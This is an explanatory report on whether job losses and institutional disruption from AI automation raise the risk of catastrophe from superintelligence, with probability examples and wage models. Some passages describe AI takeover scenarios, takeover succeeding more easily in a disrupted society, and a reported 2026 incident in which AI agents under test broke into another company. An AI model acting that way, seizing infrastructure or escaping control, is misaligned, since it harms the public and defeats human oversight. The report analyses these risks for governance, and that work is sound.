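# Automation, Social Disruption and Risk Assessment When Superintelligence Is Uncertain

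## The question and the terms it uses

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people were previously paid to do. Economists and politicians have argued since the early nineteenth century about how it affects employment, and the argument now includes artificial intelligence (AI), which can draft a contract or write a program. A separate argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system, and researchers disagree about whether anyone soon will, but some believe that building one could lead to human extinction. Both arguments matter when a government has to judge how much danger AI poses to its society as a whole.

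A bill before the United States Congress illustrates what that judgement would involve. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced that September, would require the Secretary of Energy to send Congress a plan for overseeing advanced AI and revise it at least once a year. The plan would have to evaluate the potential of tested systems to exceed human oversight, approach superintelligence, threaten economic competition (including in labour markets), undermine civil liberties and pose existential risks to humanity. The bill was still a proposal in February 2026. Any government that took on the task would also have to determine whether the items on this list affect one another, which the list leaves open.

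Suppose an official has to write a risk assessment this year. She thinks AI may take over a good deal of office work, though she is unsure how much, and she knows that superintelligence may arrive soon, late or never. Should the prospect of automation change what she writes about superintelligence? It should if mass job losses would make a society handle dangerous AI worse than it otherwise would have, or if the disruption could cause a catastrophe without superintelligence. If the two subjects were unrelated, she could put jobs in one chapter and extinction in another. Timing also matters. A superintelligence that arrives next year will enter a society whose labour markets look much as they do now, whereas one that arrives in thirty years will follow thirty more years of automation, handled well or badly. If superintelligence never arrives, the only remaining routes to catastrophe are those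 that don't require it.

### Job loss, hardship and the failure of institutions

Displacement is the loss of work or pay by people whose tasks machines or software have taken over. For example, a self-service till automates scanning goods and taking payment. If the cashier then loses her job or some of her hours, she has been displaced. If she instead moves to stocking shelves at the same wage, the shop has automated tasks without displacing anyone. Counting the tasks that AI can do therefore does not measure job losses.

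Displacement is also distinct from hardship. A displaced worker with savings and another job offer may hardly notice the change, while one with neither may lose her home. Social disruption is different from both, and means damage to how institutions such as labour markets, public finance, elections and courts function. Suppose a factory closes and its town suffers. If the unemployment fund pays out, the courts hear the eviction cases fairly and voters remove the government at the next election, there has been great hardship but the institutions have coped. Disruption begins if the fund runs out of money, people stop obeying the courts, or the defeated government stays in office.

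The United Nations' *Disaster Risk Reduction Terminology* makes a similar distinction. It defines a disaster as a "serious disruption of the functioning of a community or a society" that leads to human and economic losses. With automation, the losses may come first, and they may or may not lead to disruption. Anyone who argues straight from a forecast of lost jobs to the breakdown of government skips two steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

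Some cases are hard to classify. People lose and find jobs all the time in a healthy labour market, so job loss counts as disruption of that market only when large numbers of displaced people cannot get back into paid work. When voters swing towards a radical party, the election is still working, though the party may damage elections or courts once it is in office.

### Superintelligence and catastrophe

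The definition of superintelligence given above is close to the wording of a petition by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants the development of superintelligence halted. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* gives that wording alongside an older definition by the mathematician I.J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever". *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on the legal standing of AI, similarly describes superintelligence as having capacities beyond those of humans in almost all meaningful fields, and adds that it remains hypothetical.

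Politicians have used less demanding definitions. The U.S. Senate bill defines a superintelligent system as one that can work on its own for long periods, match or exceed humans across most domains, and potentially alter itself in ways that could get around human control. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of legislation that Sanders and Casar announced in September 2026, requires only that a system match or exceed human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks" or be able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that did most desk work as well as a competent professional might meet this definition without greatly outperforming anyone, and it could displace a great many people. Mass displacement therefore does not require superintelligence in the strict sense, and two experts who give different dates for superintelligence may mean different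 kinds of system.

Another reason to prefer the strict definition is that it does not include danger. The Senate bill's condition about self-alteration includes the words "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity", and the second of Sanders and Casar's tests is a capability for overthrow. Either wording may suit a law meant to catch dangerous systems, but an assessor who adopted it would be assuming by definition part of what she set out to estimate.

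Catastrophe means harm on the scale of a civilisation, including human extinction, lasting collapse and permanent loss of human control. It is a little wider than existential risk. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) takes that term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition covers outcomes that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Catastrophe also includes a collapse that lasted for centuries, even if people eventually rebuilt. A depression that put a third of a country's workers out of a job for ten years might well be social disruption, but it would not be a catastrophe.

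### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Specialists in floods and earthquakes treat risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015), from the United Nations office for disaster risk, uses this approach, and PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* defines all three terms. When a river floods, the hazard is the flood itself, the source of harm. Exposure is what lies in its path, such as the people, houses and workshops on the flood plain. Vulnerability is how badly they fare once the water comes, which depends on such things as the height of the floors, whether anyone sounds a siren and whether the owners can pay for repairs. The same flood can therefore kill people in one town and only damage property in another.

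Liu and colleagues write the relation as hazard times vulnerability times exposure. Suppose the river floods the plain once in a hundred years on average, a thousand houses of equal value stand there, and a flooded house loses 40 per cent of its value. The expected loss is then 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000, or the value of four houses a year. If the owners raise their floors so that a flooded house loses only 20 per cent, the expected loss falls to two houses a year, although the river floods just as often. The calculation is this simple only when the three factors don't affect one another, and often they do. For example, a levee makes floods rarer, which may encourage people to build behind it.

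The same scheme applies to threats against civilisation. Liu and colleagues complain that researchers who study existential risk have concentrated on hazards and neglected the weaknesses in institutions and culture that determine whether a society survives them; "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die". If superintelligence is the hazard, exposure is the extent to which power grids, armies and payment systems lie within its reach, and vulnerability is the condition of the society around them. (Economists use "exposure" to mean how open a person, occupation or region is to automation, which they usually estimate from an earlier mix of jobs.) In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, raises a question about vulnerability in this sense when he calls it "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature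 enough for the power that AI will bring. The official's question, put more exactly, is whether disruption from automation is a risk factor, meaning a condition that raises the probability of catastrophe without being the catastrophe itself.

Liu and colleagues concede that the scheme says little about hazards so large that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that goes wrong and makes this part of space uninhabitable. It is unclear whether superintelligence is more like that experiment or the flood. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that theories of governance presuppose that those who govern and those they govern have minds of comparable power, and that the core requirements of governance fail when they do not. If that is right, a well-ordered society might fare little better against a superintelligence than a disordered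 one. Disruption would then matter mainly before the system exists, by affecting whether anyone builds it and how carefully.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for cases like the town in the example, which had a known rate of flooding. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he says there is risk when calculation or past statistics give the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances. An insurer with ten thousand houses and a century of river levels cannot predict which houses will flood, but it can estimate roughly how many will, and so, as Knight explains, convert the losses into a fixed cost. Knight uses "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group, because the situation is "in a high degree unique".

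Knight thought that people in a unique situation still turn their opinion into a probability and act on it much as they would on any other. In 2026 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher formerly at Google DeepMind, put the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or derail civilisation at roughly one in three. According to NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026), he said the figure was intuitive and did not come from a formal model. Such an estimate is legitimate, but it reflects one informed person's confidence, whereas the insurer's number is based on records of past floods. Breakthrough Journal's sceptical essay *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects to treating the first kind of number as if it were the second, and favours examining the actual pathways to disaster.

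Knight found it hard to imagine an intelligent person treating a single gamble as wholly isolated from the others in a lifetime, unless it put his whole fortune or his life at stake. A society that risks catastrophe is making that exceptional kind of gamble, because it would have no later chance to recover its losses.

*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research institute RAND, applies the term "deep uncertainty" to situations where experts or interested parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the possible outcomes. A coastal city planning for the year 2100 faces deep uncertainty if its scientists disagree about how fast the sea will rise and its residents disagree about whether to build a wall or leave. Uncertainty about how the system works can be the most damaging kind, because a forecaster may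 carefully estimate every quantity in a model and still have the wrong model. Most forecasts of Channel Tunnel traffic left out budget airlines and the ferry companies' price cuts, and twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, passenger numbers had still not reached the forecasts.

AI meets all of RAND's conditions. Researchers disagree about whether AI that helps design better AI will set off runaway improvement, and they give widely different odds of disaster. Citizens don't agree on how much prosperity to give up for a small reduction in the chance of extinction.

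### What is uncertain about superintelligence

It is uncertain whether superintelligence is possible soon. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote in 2026 that it "is arriving". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* treats his post as an implicit response to a mathematician at Anthropic, who believed that he and the company's chatbot had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. Nobody had verified the proof. Even a verified proof would not settle the question, because the definition of superintelligence covers essentially all cognitive tasks, not just mathematics. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that present systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. Published predictions of when superintelligence will arrive range from next year to many decades away, and *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits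 of Governance* points out that researchers' survey answers depend partly on how the question is framed.

What a superintelligence could do is a separate question from when it will arrive. Someone could expect it next year and think it will serve people very well, or expect it in 2100 and think it will kill everyone. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about such systems, says in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that one built with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the danger of an unstoppable takeover is overblown and worries more that a few owners will control AI and, through it, everyone's information. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, fears both. He has written that developers cannot control even today's AI, and that if they did manage to control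 superintelligence, a handful of people would command it.

*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026), a paper on programming with AI agents, describes AI overtaking human engineers "task by task and project by project, long before any general superintelligence". If so, a government might have years of warning as AI overtakes people in some kinds of work first. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research, which would shorten the time between the first clear sign of superintelligence and its arrival.

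People must also recognise a warning sign when it comes. In 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, believes that the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. Writers in Breakthrough Journal see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, though they do find cause for concern. If informed people cannot agree on whether that was a warning, they may not agree on the next one either. This matters to the official because a country with ten years' notice could repair its courts and benefit system after the alarm, while a country with ten weeks' notice would have to rely on the institutions it already had.

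### Kinds of evidence

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, or a catastrophe caused by automation, so all the evidence on the official's question is indirect. History can show how societies responded to earlier machines and how long they took, but those machines could do little mental work. Statistical studies of industrial robots compare places that automated more with places that automated less. They can partly separate cause from coincidence, but they measure outcomes such as jobs and votes, which are several steps short of collapse. In survey experiments, researchers randomly give people different information, for instance about AI, and compare their answers. This can show how the information affects opinions that day, but not what the same people would do after a year without work. Observations of AI's effects in 2025 and 2026 concern the relevant technology but cover a very short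 period. Forecasts address superintelligence directly, but they are judgements like Turner's, even when collected from hundreds of people. To decide how job losses should change her estimate of the risk of catastrophe, an assessor has to combine several of these kinds of evidence, and she must rely mostly on theory for the last step, from damaged institutions to catastrophe.

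## Four ways disruption could change the odds of catastrophe

Most writing about catastrophe from AI describes a single event, in which a superintelligent system acquires a goal that its makers did not intend and people permanently lose control of it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which AI does many smaller kinds of damage that together weaken a society until some shock breaks it. Job losses are among the causes in the accumulative hypothesis but hardly matter in the decisive one.

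### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh illustrates a decisive catastrophe with Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. All the harm starts from that one system and spreads quickly through the factories, markets and power grids connected to it. Acquiring computers makes the system more capable, which helps it acquire more, and people have less chance of stopping it each time. Nothing limits this growth the way a shortage of prey eventually limits the number of predators. The argument assumes that someone builds a superintelligence with a harmful goal, that it can reach the infrastructure it needs, and that no institution can correct what happens afterwards. If the last assumption is right, the state of the labour market makes little difference.

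An accumulative catastrophe starts with many AI systems, none of which need be superintelligent. At first, each system damages only the part of society it touches, such as the job market or the news. The damage then spreads through the connections between these parts, and the problems make one another worse. As they build up, society loses its ability to correct itself, and each new problem is more likely to deepen the existing ones. Eventually, a shock that society would once have absorbed causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

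Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a fictional 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Few new jobs have appeared, because AI systems do their own maintenance, and corporations have resisted the taxes that would pay for a proper basic income. Fake videos have ruined public debate, governments watch everyone, and criminals break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids blacks out much of three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments struggle to restore order because nobody trusts what they hear. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

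Unemployment is only one of five strands in this story, and a cyberattack triggers the final collapse. To blame automation for the collapse, one would have to argue that the same attack would have done less lasting damage to a society with full employment but the same surveillance and fake videos. The story also depends on damage building up faster than people repair it. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but assumes that society generally becomes more fragile. Damage would not accumulate if, for example, a government lost a tenth of its revenue in one crisis but recovered all of it before the next.

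Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that the complexity is real and is a reason to build systems that monitor for early signs of instability. That seems sensible, but she leaves others to work out where the critical thresholds lie. Until someone does, it is hard to name an observation that would count against the hypothesis.

Liu and colleagues make a related argument about vulnerability. They say studies of past civilisations indicate that even a small outside shock can destabilise a vulnerable society, whereas a robust one may survive a cataclysm. They list unemployment through automation among several trends that fall short of catastrophe but could make the public deeply anxious about technology or distrustful of regulation. Governments might then pass rushed and counterproductive laws, or find it harder to cooperate with one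 another, which would hamper their work on climate change and synthetic biology as well as on AI. This argument assumes less than Kasirzadeh's because the harms need only make a society worse at dealing with later problems, even if they never add up to a collapse.

The philosopher Toby Ord calls a condition of this kind a risk factor. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor*, a short reference entry that cites his book *The Precipice* (2020), pairs the term with its opposite, a security factor, which makes existential catastrophe less likely. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord suggested a rough measure of a risk factor: how much of the coming century's risk would disappear if the factor were ruled out. For war between great powers, he estimated perhaps a tenth. He also named mass unemployment from AI as a risk factor, but gave no figure. He wondered what radical policies distressed nations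 might consider when many of their citizens no longer earned wages, and recalled the twentieth century's experiments with communism and totalitarianism.

### Four routes from disruption to the estimate

Disruption could affect the official's estimate in four ways. It could cause a catastrophe directly, weaken the response to a superintelligence, change how fast AI develops, or give her evidence of how advanced AI has become.

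Direct harm does not require superintelligence. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, assumes a world in which no single actor dominates, people can keep up with the pace of change, and no AI agent pursues one goal without limit. He argues that even then, harms from AI could interact to do far more damage together than separately. Unemployment and inequality may lead to unrest that weakens the state. One emergency may use up resources a country needs for the next, just as Britain's health system had little spare capacity at the peaks of Covid. Rich people with private hospitals and gated communities may notice less of the damage and have less reason to address it.

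Whether harm of this kind counts as catastrophe depends on the definition. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives societal breakdown after mass unemployment as an example of second-order effects that researchers often neglect. Chin's definition of catastrophic risk includes severe disruption to the global social and political order, so a bad enough wave of automation would qualify by itself. Under the stricter definition set out earlier, analysts still have to explain how the disruption leads to catastrophe.

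A disrupted society may also handle superintelligence worse. Bales thinks an attempted takeover could succeed in such a society when it would have failed in ours. If a few people already hold most of the power, an AI system that works for one of them starts with a large share of it and has fewer rivals to defeat. Some people use this to explain why the Spanish found it easier to conquer much of South America, where power was concentrated, than North America, where it was diffuse. A society that cannot agree on basic facts will also be slower to recognise the danger and coordinate against it. An AI system could therefore succeed with less ability, and would run less risk in trying.

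This effect should be largest for systems of intermediate power. Almost any society could stop a weak system, and no society could stop the strongest ones if the decisive hypothesis is right about them. Disruption changes the outcome when a system would defeat a disorderly society but not an orderly one.

Disruption could slow AI progress or speed it up. Displaced workers may vote for governments that restrict AI. Bales accepts that dramatic accidents might encourage careful regulation and that a crisis might make people warier of a takeover. But he doubts that they would be better off overall, because the same crisis would reduce their capacity to act. Disruption might also speed AI up, because a government with falling revenue and angry voters may see faster AI as its best hope of growth, or fear that a rival will get there first. Ord told Fitch that friction between great powers was the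 background to the nuclear escalation of the Cold War, and AI could follow the same pattern. If backlash slows AI more than these pressures speed it up, disruption is partly a security factor. How much it has slowed AI so far has to be judged from the evidence from 2025 and 2026.

Disruption can change the official's estimate by serving as evidence, even if it doesn't affect AI or society's defences. If AI displaces lawyers, programmers and accountants within a few years, it can probably do a wide range of mental work, which gives her some reason to think that superintelligence is closer than she had supposed. But the inference is far from certain, because firms may adopt a system that makes more mistakes than their staff did if it costs much less, a possibility Bales raises in discussing accidents. Wide automation would then be stronger evidence of AI's low price than of its ability. Very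 capable AI may also spread slowly if laws or habits hold it back, so a stable labour market should reassure her only a little.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the routes combine. Suppose the official is assessing the years up to 2050 and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of superintelligence in that time. She puts the chance of severe disruption from automation at 80 per cent if superintelligence arrives and 30 per cent if it doesn't. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent if both happen, 10 per cent with superintelligence alone, 2 per cent with disruption alone, and 0.2 per cent with neither.

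Suppose first that the government prevents the disruption without changing AI. The chance of superintelligence is still 30 per cent, so the risk of catastrophe is 0.3 × 10 per cent plus 0.7 × 0.2 per cent, or about 3.1 per cent. If something instead causes disruption, again without changing AI, the risk is 0.3 × 20 per cent plus 0.7 × 2 per cent, or 7.4 per cent. Of the extra 4.3 percentage points, 3.0 come from the cases with superintelligence, where the disrupted society copes less well, and 1.3 from the cases without it, where disruption does harm directly.

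Now suppose that the official sees severe disruption happen without anyone having imposed it. Beforehand, there was a 24 per cent chance of disruption with superintelligence (0.3 × 0.8) and a 21 per cent chance of disruption without it (0.7 × 0.3). She can now discard every case without disruption, which leaves 45 per cent of the original probability. The chance of superintelligence has therefore risen to 53 per cent (24/45). The risk of catastrophe is 0.53 × 20 per cent plus 0.47 × 2 per cent, or about 11.6 per cent.

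| What happens | Chance of superintelligence | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Government prevents disruption, AI unchanged | 30% | 3.1% |
| Something imposes disruption, AI unchanged | 30% | 7.4% |
| Official observes disruption | 53% | 11.6% |
| Official observes no disruption | 11% | 1.3% |
| Imposed disruption, and backlash halves the chance of superintelligence | 15% | 4.7% |
| Imposed disruption, and competition raises the chance of superintelligence | 40% | 9.2% |

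Before the official knows whether there will be disruption, she puts the overall risk at 5.9 per cent. Ruling disruption out would reduce it to 3.1 per cent, so by Ord's measure disruption accounts for nearly half of the total. Ord's figure for great-power war was only a tenth of the total, so the invented numbers in this example make disruption a very large risk factor. More modest numbers would give a smaller effect.

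### Why causing disruption differs from observing it

A third of office workers could lose their jobs in the same year in two countries for different reasons. In one, new AI systems can do work that no earlier system could, while in the other, parliament has repealed a law that stopped firms from using systems they had owned for a decade. Both countries may be less able to cope with a superintelligence, but only the first country's job losses are new evidence about what AI can do. The repeal corresponds to imposed disruption, at 7.4 per cent. Someone who sees the job losses without knowing the reason is in the position of the official who observes disruption, at 11.6 per cent.

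The distinction matters for policy because a government can remove the disruption without removing its cause. Suppose the official observes severe disruption and persuades her government to repair all of the damage. If the repair returns society to its undisrupted condition, the risk falls from 11.6 to about 5.4 per cent. It remains well above 3.1 per cent because superintelligence is still as likely as the job losses had suggested. A government that subsidised wages until unemployment looked normal would therefore be wrong to treat the normal unemployment as evidence that AI wasn't very capable.

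The official could also count the same evidence twice. The rise in her estimate from 30 to 53 per cent depends on disruption being 80 per cent likely if superintelligence is coming and 30 per cent likely if it isn't. Suppose she has already raised her estimate after reading test results showing that AI can do most office work. She then learns little from the job losses, and given the test results, disruption may be nearly as likely without superintelligence as with it. She should still count the harm that disruption does to society's defences, since the test results don't measure it.

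### When backlash lowers the total, and when it only delays it

Backlash can offset the harm from disruption, but in this example it has to make superintelligence much less likely. Let p be the chance of superintelligence after the backlash. The risk in a disrupted society is then 20 per cent of p plus 2 per cent of the remainder, which equals the undisrupted 3.1 per cent when p is about 6.3 per cent. A backlash would therefore have to cut the chance of superintelligence by nearly four-fifths, from 30 per cent to below 6.3 per cent, for disruption to lower the total risk. A backlash that halved the chance would still leave the risk higher than it would have been without disruption.

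The calculation also stops at 2050. Suppose voters win a moratorium on advanced AI that cuts the chance of superintelligence before then to 5 per cent. The risk up to 2050 falls to 2.9 per cent, and the official can report that disruption has made her country slightly safer. But suppose a later parliament lifts the moratorium, and the other 25 percentage points of probability move to the 2050s and 2060s. Superintelligence is then as likely to arrive eventually as it was before, and if society is still disrupted when it does, the total risk over the longer period returns to about 7.4 per cent.

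Delay can still be worthwhile if people make use of it. Suppose society recovers before any late arrival of superintelligence. It still faces a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe during the disrupted years, but a late arrival then carries a 10 per cent chance rather than 20. The total chance is a little over 5 per cent, and better safety research during the delay would lower it further. If people only argued about AI during that time, they would gain some extra years, which have value in themselves, but they would not reduce the eventual danger.

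### Would the collapse last?

The 2 per cent for disruption alone depends on the accumulative argument. The most serious doubt about that argument is whether the outcome it predicts would be a catastrophe, since people have survived the collapse of earlier civilisations and built new ones. Kasirzadeh considers this objection and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier civilisation, so trouble in one region can quickly spread everywhere, as it did with Covid.

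This answers only part of the objection. Covid shows that a disaster can spread quickly round the world, but economies reopened within a few years, so it doesn't show that the disaster will last. Connection does make recovery harder in one respect, because when every country is in trouble at once, none is left undamaged to help the rest. Even so, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people are widely dispersed and live in varied circumstances, and that some may be able to adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. They treat the start of the harm, its spread, the failure to stop it and the failure to recover as separate steps, each of which needs its own argument. Kasirzadeh describes the start and the spread in the most detail, and says much less about why nobody could rebuild in the following two centuries.

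Bales offers a better reply, in which the permanent outcome is a bad but stable order. A disrupted society might let power collect in very few hands, and those people could use surveillance and autonomous weapons to keep it. Alternatively, competition might push governments and companies to hand one decision after another to AI, until no group could take the decisions back without losing to its rivals. Neither outcome requires society to stay in ruins. Ord described to Fitch both a world where a ruined environment leaves people as foragers forever and one where a global totalitarian regime never falls.

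This reply addresses permanence more directly, but it also has weaknesses. No past dictatorship has lasted forever, and Bales calls all his pathways speculative. Sienicki and Sienicki add that handing decisions to AI is not permanent disempowerment as long as people keep a realistic way of taking them back. A regime that relied on AI to police the whole world might also need systems close to superintelligence, and the pathway would then no longer show that disruption is enough to cause catastrophe without superintelligence. However, a collapse that lasted for centuries would count as a catastrophe here even if it were not permanent. This makes the accumulative argument easier to defend than it would be under Kasirzadeh's own definition, which requires a decline with no recovery.

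Automation seems much more likely to cause a depression, a wave of coups or a lost generation of workers than any of these endings. How much this doubt matters depends on how likely the official thinks superintelligence is. If she decides that disruption alone adds nothing to the background risk of 0.2 per cent, the total risk under imposed disruption in the example is 6.1 per cent instead of 7.4. That is still almost double the risk without disruption, because most of the increase came from handling superintelligence badly. For a sceptic who gives superintelligence a 3 per cent chance but accepts the example's other original numbers, disruption raises the risk from about 0.5 to 2.5 per cent, and more than four-fifths of the increase is direct harm. The less likely he thinks superintelligence is, the more his estimate depends on whether a collapse without it would last.

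## How automation could weaken taxes, bargaining power and the state

Automation could damage institutions most obviously through its effect on pay. Wages fund most household spending and a large part of government revenue, and workers can bargain because employers need them. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when automation raises or lowers pay, but they cannot say which AI will do.

### What decides whether wages rise

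Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks that firms assign either to labour or to capital, which here means machines and software. Suppose a translation agency buys software that drafts translations. Its translators no longer write the drafts, so demand for their labour falls, which is called the displacement effect. But translations now cost less, so the agency may win more customers and need more people to check the drafts, and the customers have money left to spend elsewhere. The resulting increase in demand for labour is the productivity effect. The agency may also start selling a service nobody offered before, such as rewriting a video game's jokes for forty countries. The demand for labour from such new tasks is the reinstatement effect.

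Total labour income equals output multiplied by labour's share of it. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60 per cent, and automation then cuts their share to 45 per cent. If output rises to 120, workers receive 54 and are worse off on average. If it rises to 150, they receive 67.5. They break even at an output of about 133. Software that is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces is therefore worse for wages than software that is far better than they were, because it displaces them without raising output much.

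In the model, automation always lowers labour's share and new tasks always raise it, so the long-run result depends on which happens faster. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a paper on rapid adoption of AI, cites evidence that the two effects have roughly cancelled out over long periods. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, quote an estimate that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. But the balance is not guaranteed, and Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment in the three decades before their article to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and to weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth.

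### Rising wages before a collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, doubt that new tasks would keep creating work for people as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that can perform all the tasks humans can, which is a less demanding standard than superintelligence. They break work down into elementary operations and point out that a new job usually recombines existing operations. Writing instructions for a chatbot, for example, involves deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before chatbots existed. An AI system that could perform every elementary operation could also do the new jobs as soon as they appeared.

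Their model ranks tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines or people can do the tasks below a certain point in the ranking, and only people can do those above it. That point moves up over time. The tasks are complements, so extra output from one is a poor substitute for another. A restaurant that cooks ten times as many meals, for example, gains little if nobody can serve them. As machines take over more tasks, workers concentrate on those that remain. These tasks now limit the output of the whole economy, so the people who do them earn more.

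This continues only while labour is scarcer than capital in the tasks each performs. If Φ is the automated share of tasks, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, each automated task has K/Φ units of capital and each remaining task has L/(1 − Φ) units of labour. Labour is therefore scarcer as long as K/L is greater than Φ/(1 − Φ). Beyond that point, there are so many workers for the remaining tasks that an extra worker adds no more to output than an extra unit of capital does, and earns no more than it does.

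In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labour and the tasks are strong complements. Their equations then give these results, with output and wages both set at 1 before any automation:

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
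| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

In this illustrative example, wages rise more than sixfold, peak when machines do a little over 80 per cent of tasks, and then fall by about 85 per cent as machines take over a further 10 per cent. Output never falls. Just before the decline in wages, an economist would see a long record of strong wage growth. The example holds capital fixed, treats all workers as interchangeable and assumes that everyone finds work, so displacement appears as low pay, whereas a real economy would probably have unemployment too.

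When the model allows people to save and invest, new capital makes labour scarcer again and pushes wages up, while automation at this late stage pushes them down. If some tasks always remain beyond machines, the outcome depends on how quickly the unautomated share shrinks. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, faster automation means faster wage growth as long as that share shrinks by less than 9 per cent a year. Between 9 and 18 per cent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18 per cent, capital accumulates too slowly to offset automation, and wages eventually stagnate. If machines can eventually do everything people do, wages collapse however much people save.

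The simulations cover four scenarios. In "business as usual", the unautomated share of tasks shrinks by 1 per cent a year, and wages and output both rise indefinitely, with output growing by about 2 per cent a year. In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything after twenty years; wages grow slightly at first, then collapse before the twenty years are up. In an aggressive version, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three. In the last scenario, automation is rapid at first but leaves many difficult tasks undone. Wages collapse there too, but begin to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated. A society could therefore face a severe wage crisis even if AI never learned to do everything.

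Korinek and Suh find that if a society reserves enough jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges, wages can keep rising after full automation becomes technically possible. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) describes another way human work could survive. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth requires, from supplementary work, which it doesn't, and expects computers to take over all the bottleneck work but perhaps not all the supplementary work. He argues that much of today's work "may never be automated" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) because it isn't important enough to be worth the computing power. But in his model, wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce the work. Most people could have jobs, perhaps tolerably paid ones, while labour's share of national income fell towards zero.

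### Calm labour markets and slow diffusion

Korinek and Suh's four simulations all start from the same economy, in which machines do about 61 per cent of tasks and labour receives 66 per cent of income. An official with only the first year or two of wage data would have trouble telling business as usual from the baseline AGI scenario. The two differ in whether the complexity of human work has an upper limit and how soon machines will reach it, and labour statistics don't measure either.

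Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI will eventually do everything people do. If it will, she would expect a calm labour market today with 95 per cent probability; if it won't, with 98 per cent. Seeing a calm market then lowers her estimate from 30 per cent to about 29. These figures are invented, but any pair of probabilities this close together would have much the same effect. She therefore remains almost as uncertain about disruption as she is about what AI will be able to do.

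Payroll data can also exaggerate displacement in the early stages, a problem Esposito and Zhang examine, because existing firms record job losses promptly while new work often appears in new firms and reaches the statistics years later. In American data up to the first quarter of 2026, they found no relation between an industry's exposure to language models and its gains or losses of jobs. Their model predicts this result at the observed speed of adoption, but they concede that they would also see it if AI had no effect on payrolls.

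In the best-known case against expecting upheaval, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread over decades, much as electricity did. A laboratory can release a more capable model in a few months, but businesses then have to build useful products around it and reorganise their work, and regulators and customers have to accept the result. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising and controlling AI, which would create many new tasks.

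Esposito and Zhang recount that factories replaced their old drive systems with electric motors only gradually, because firms also had to redesign their layouts and production processes. Esposito and Zhang's simulations suggest that the pace of change greatly affects how many paid hours are lost. A sudden improvement in AI cuts paid hours by 4.6 per cent at once, while the same improvement spread over seven years cuts them by only about a quarter of one per cent, and hours recover after about seven years. The slower pace gives existing products time to expand and new ones time to arrive.

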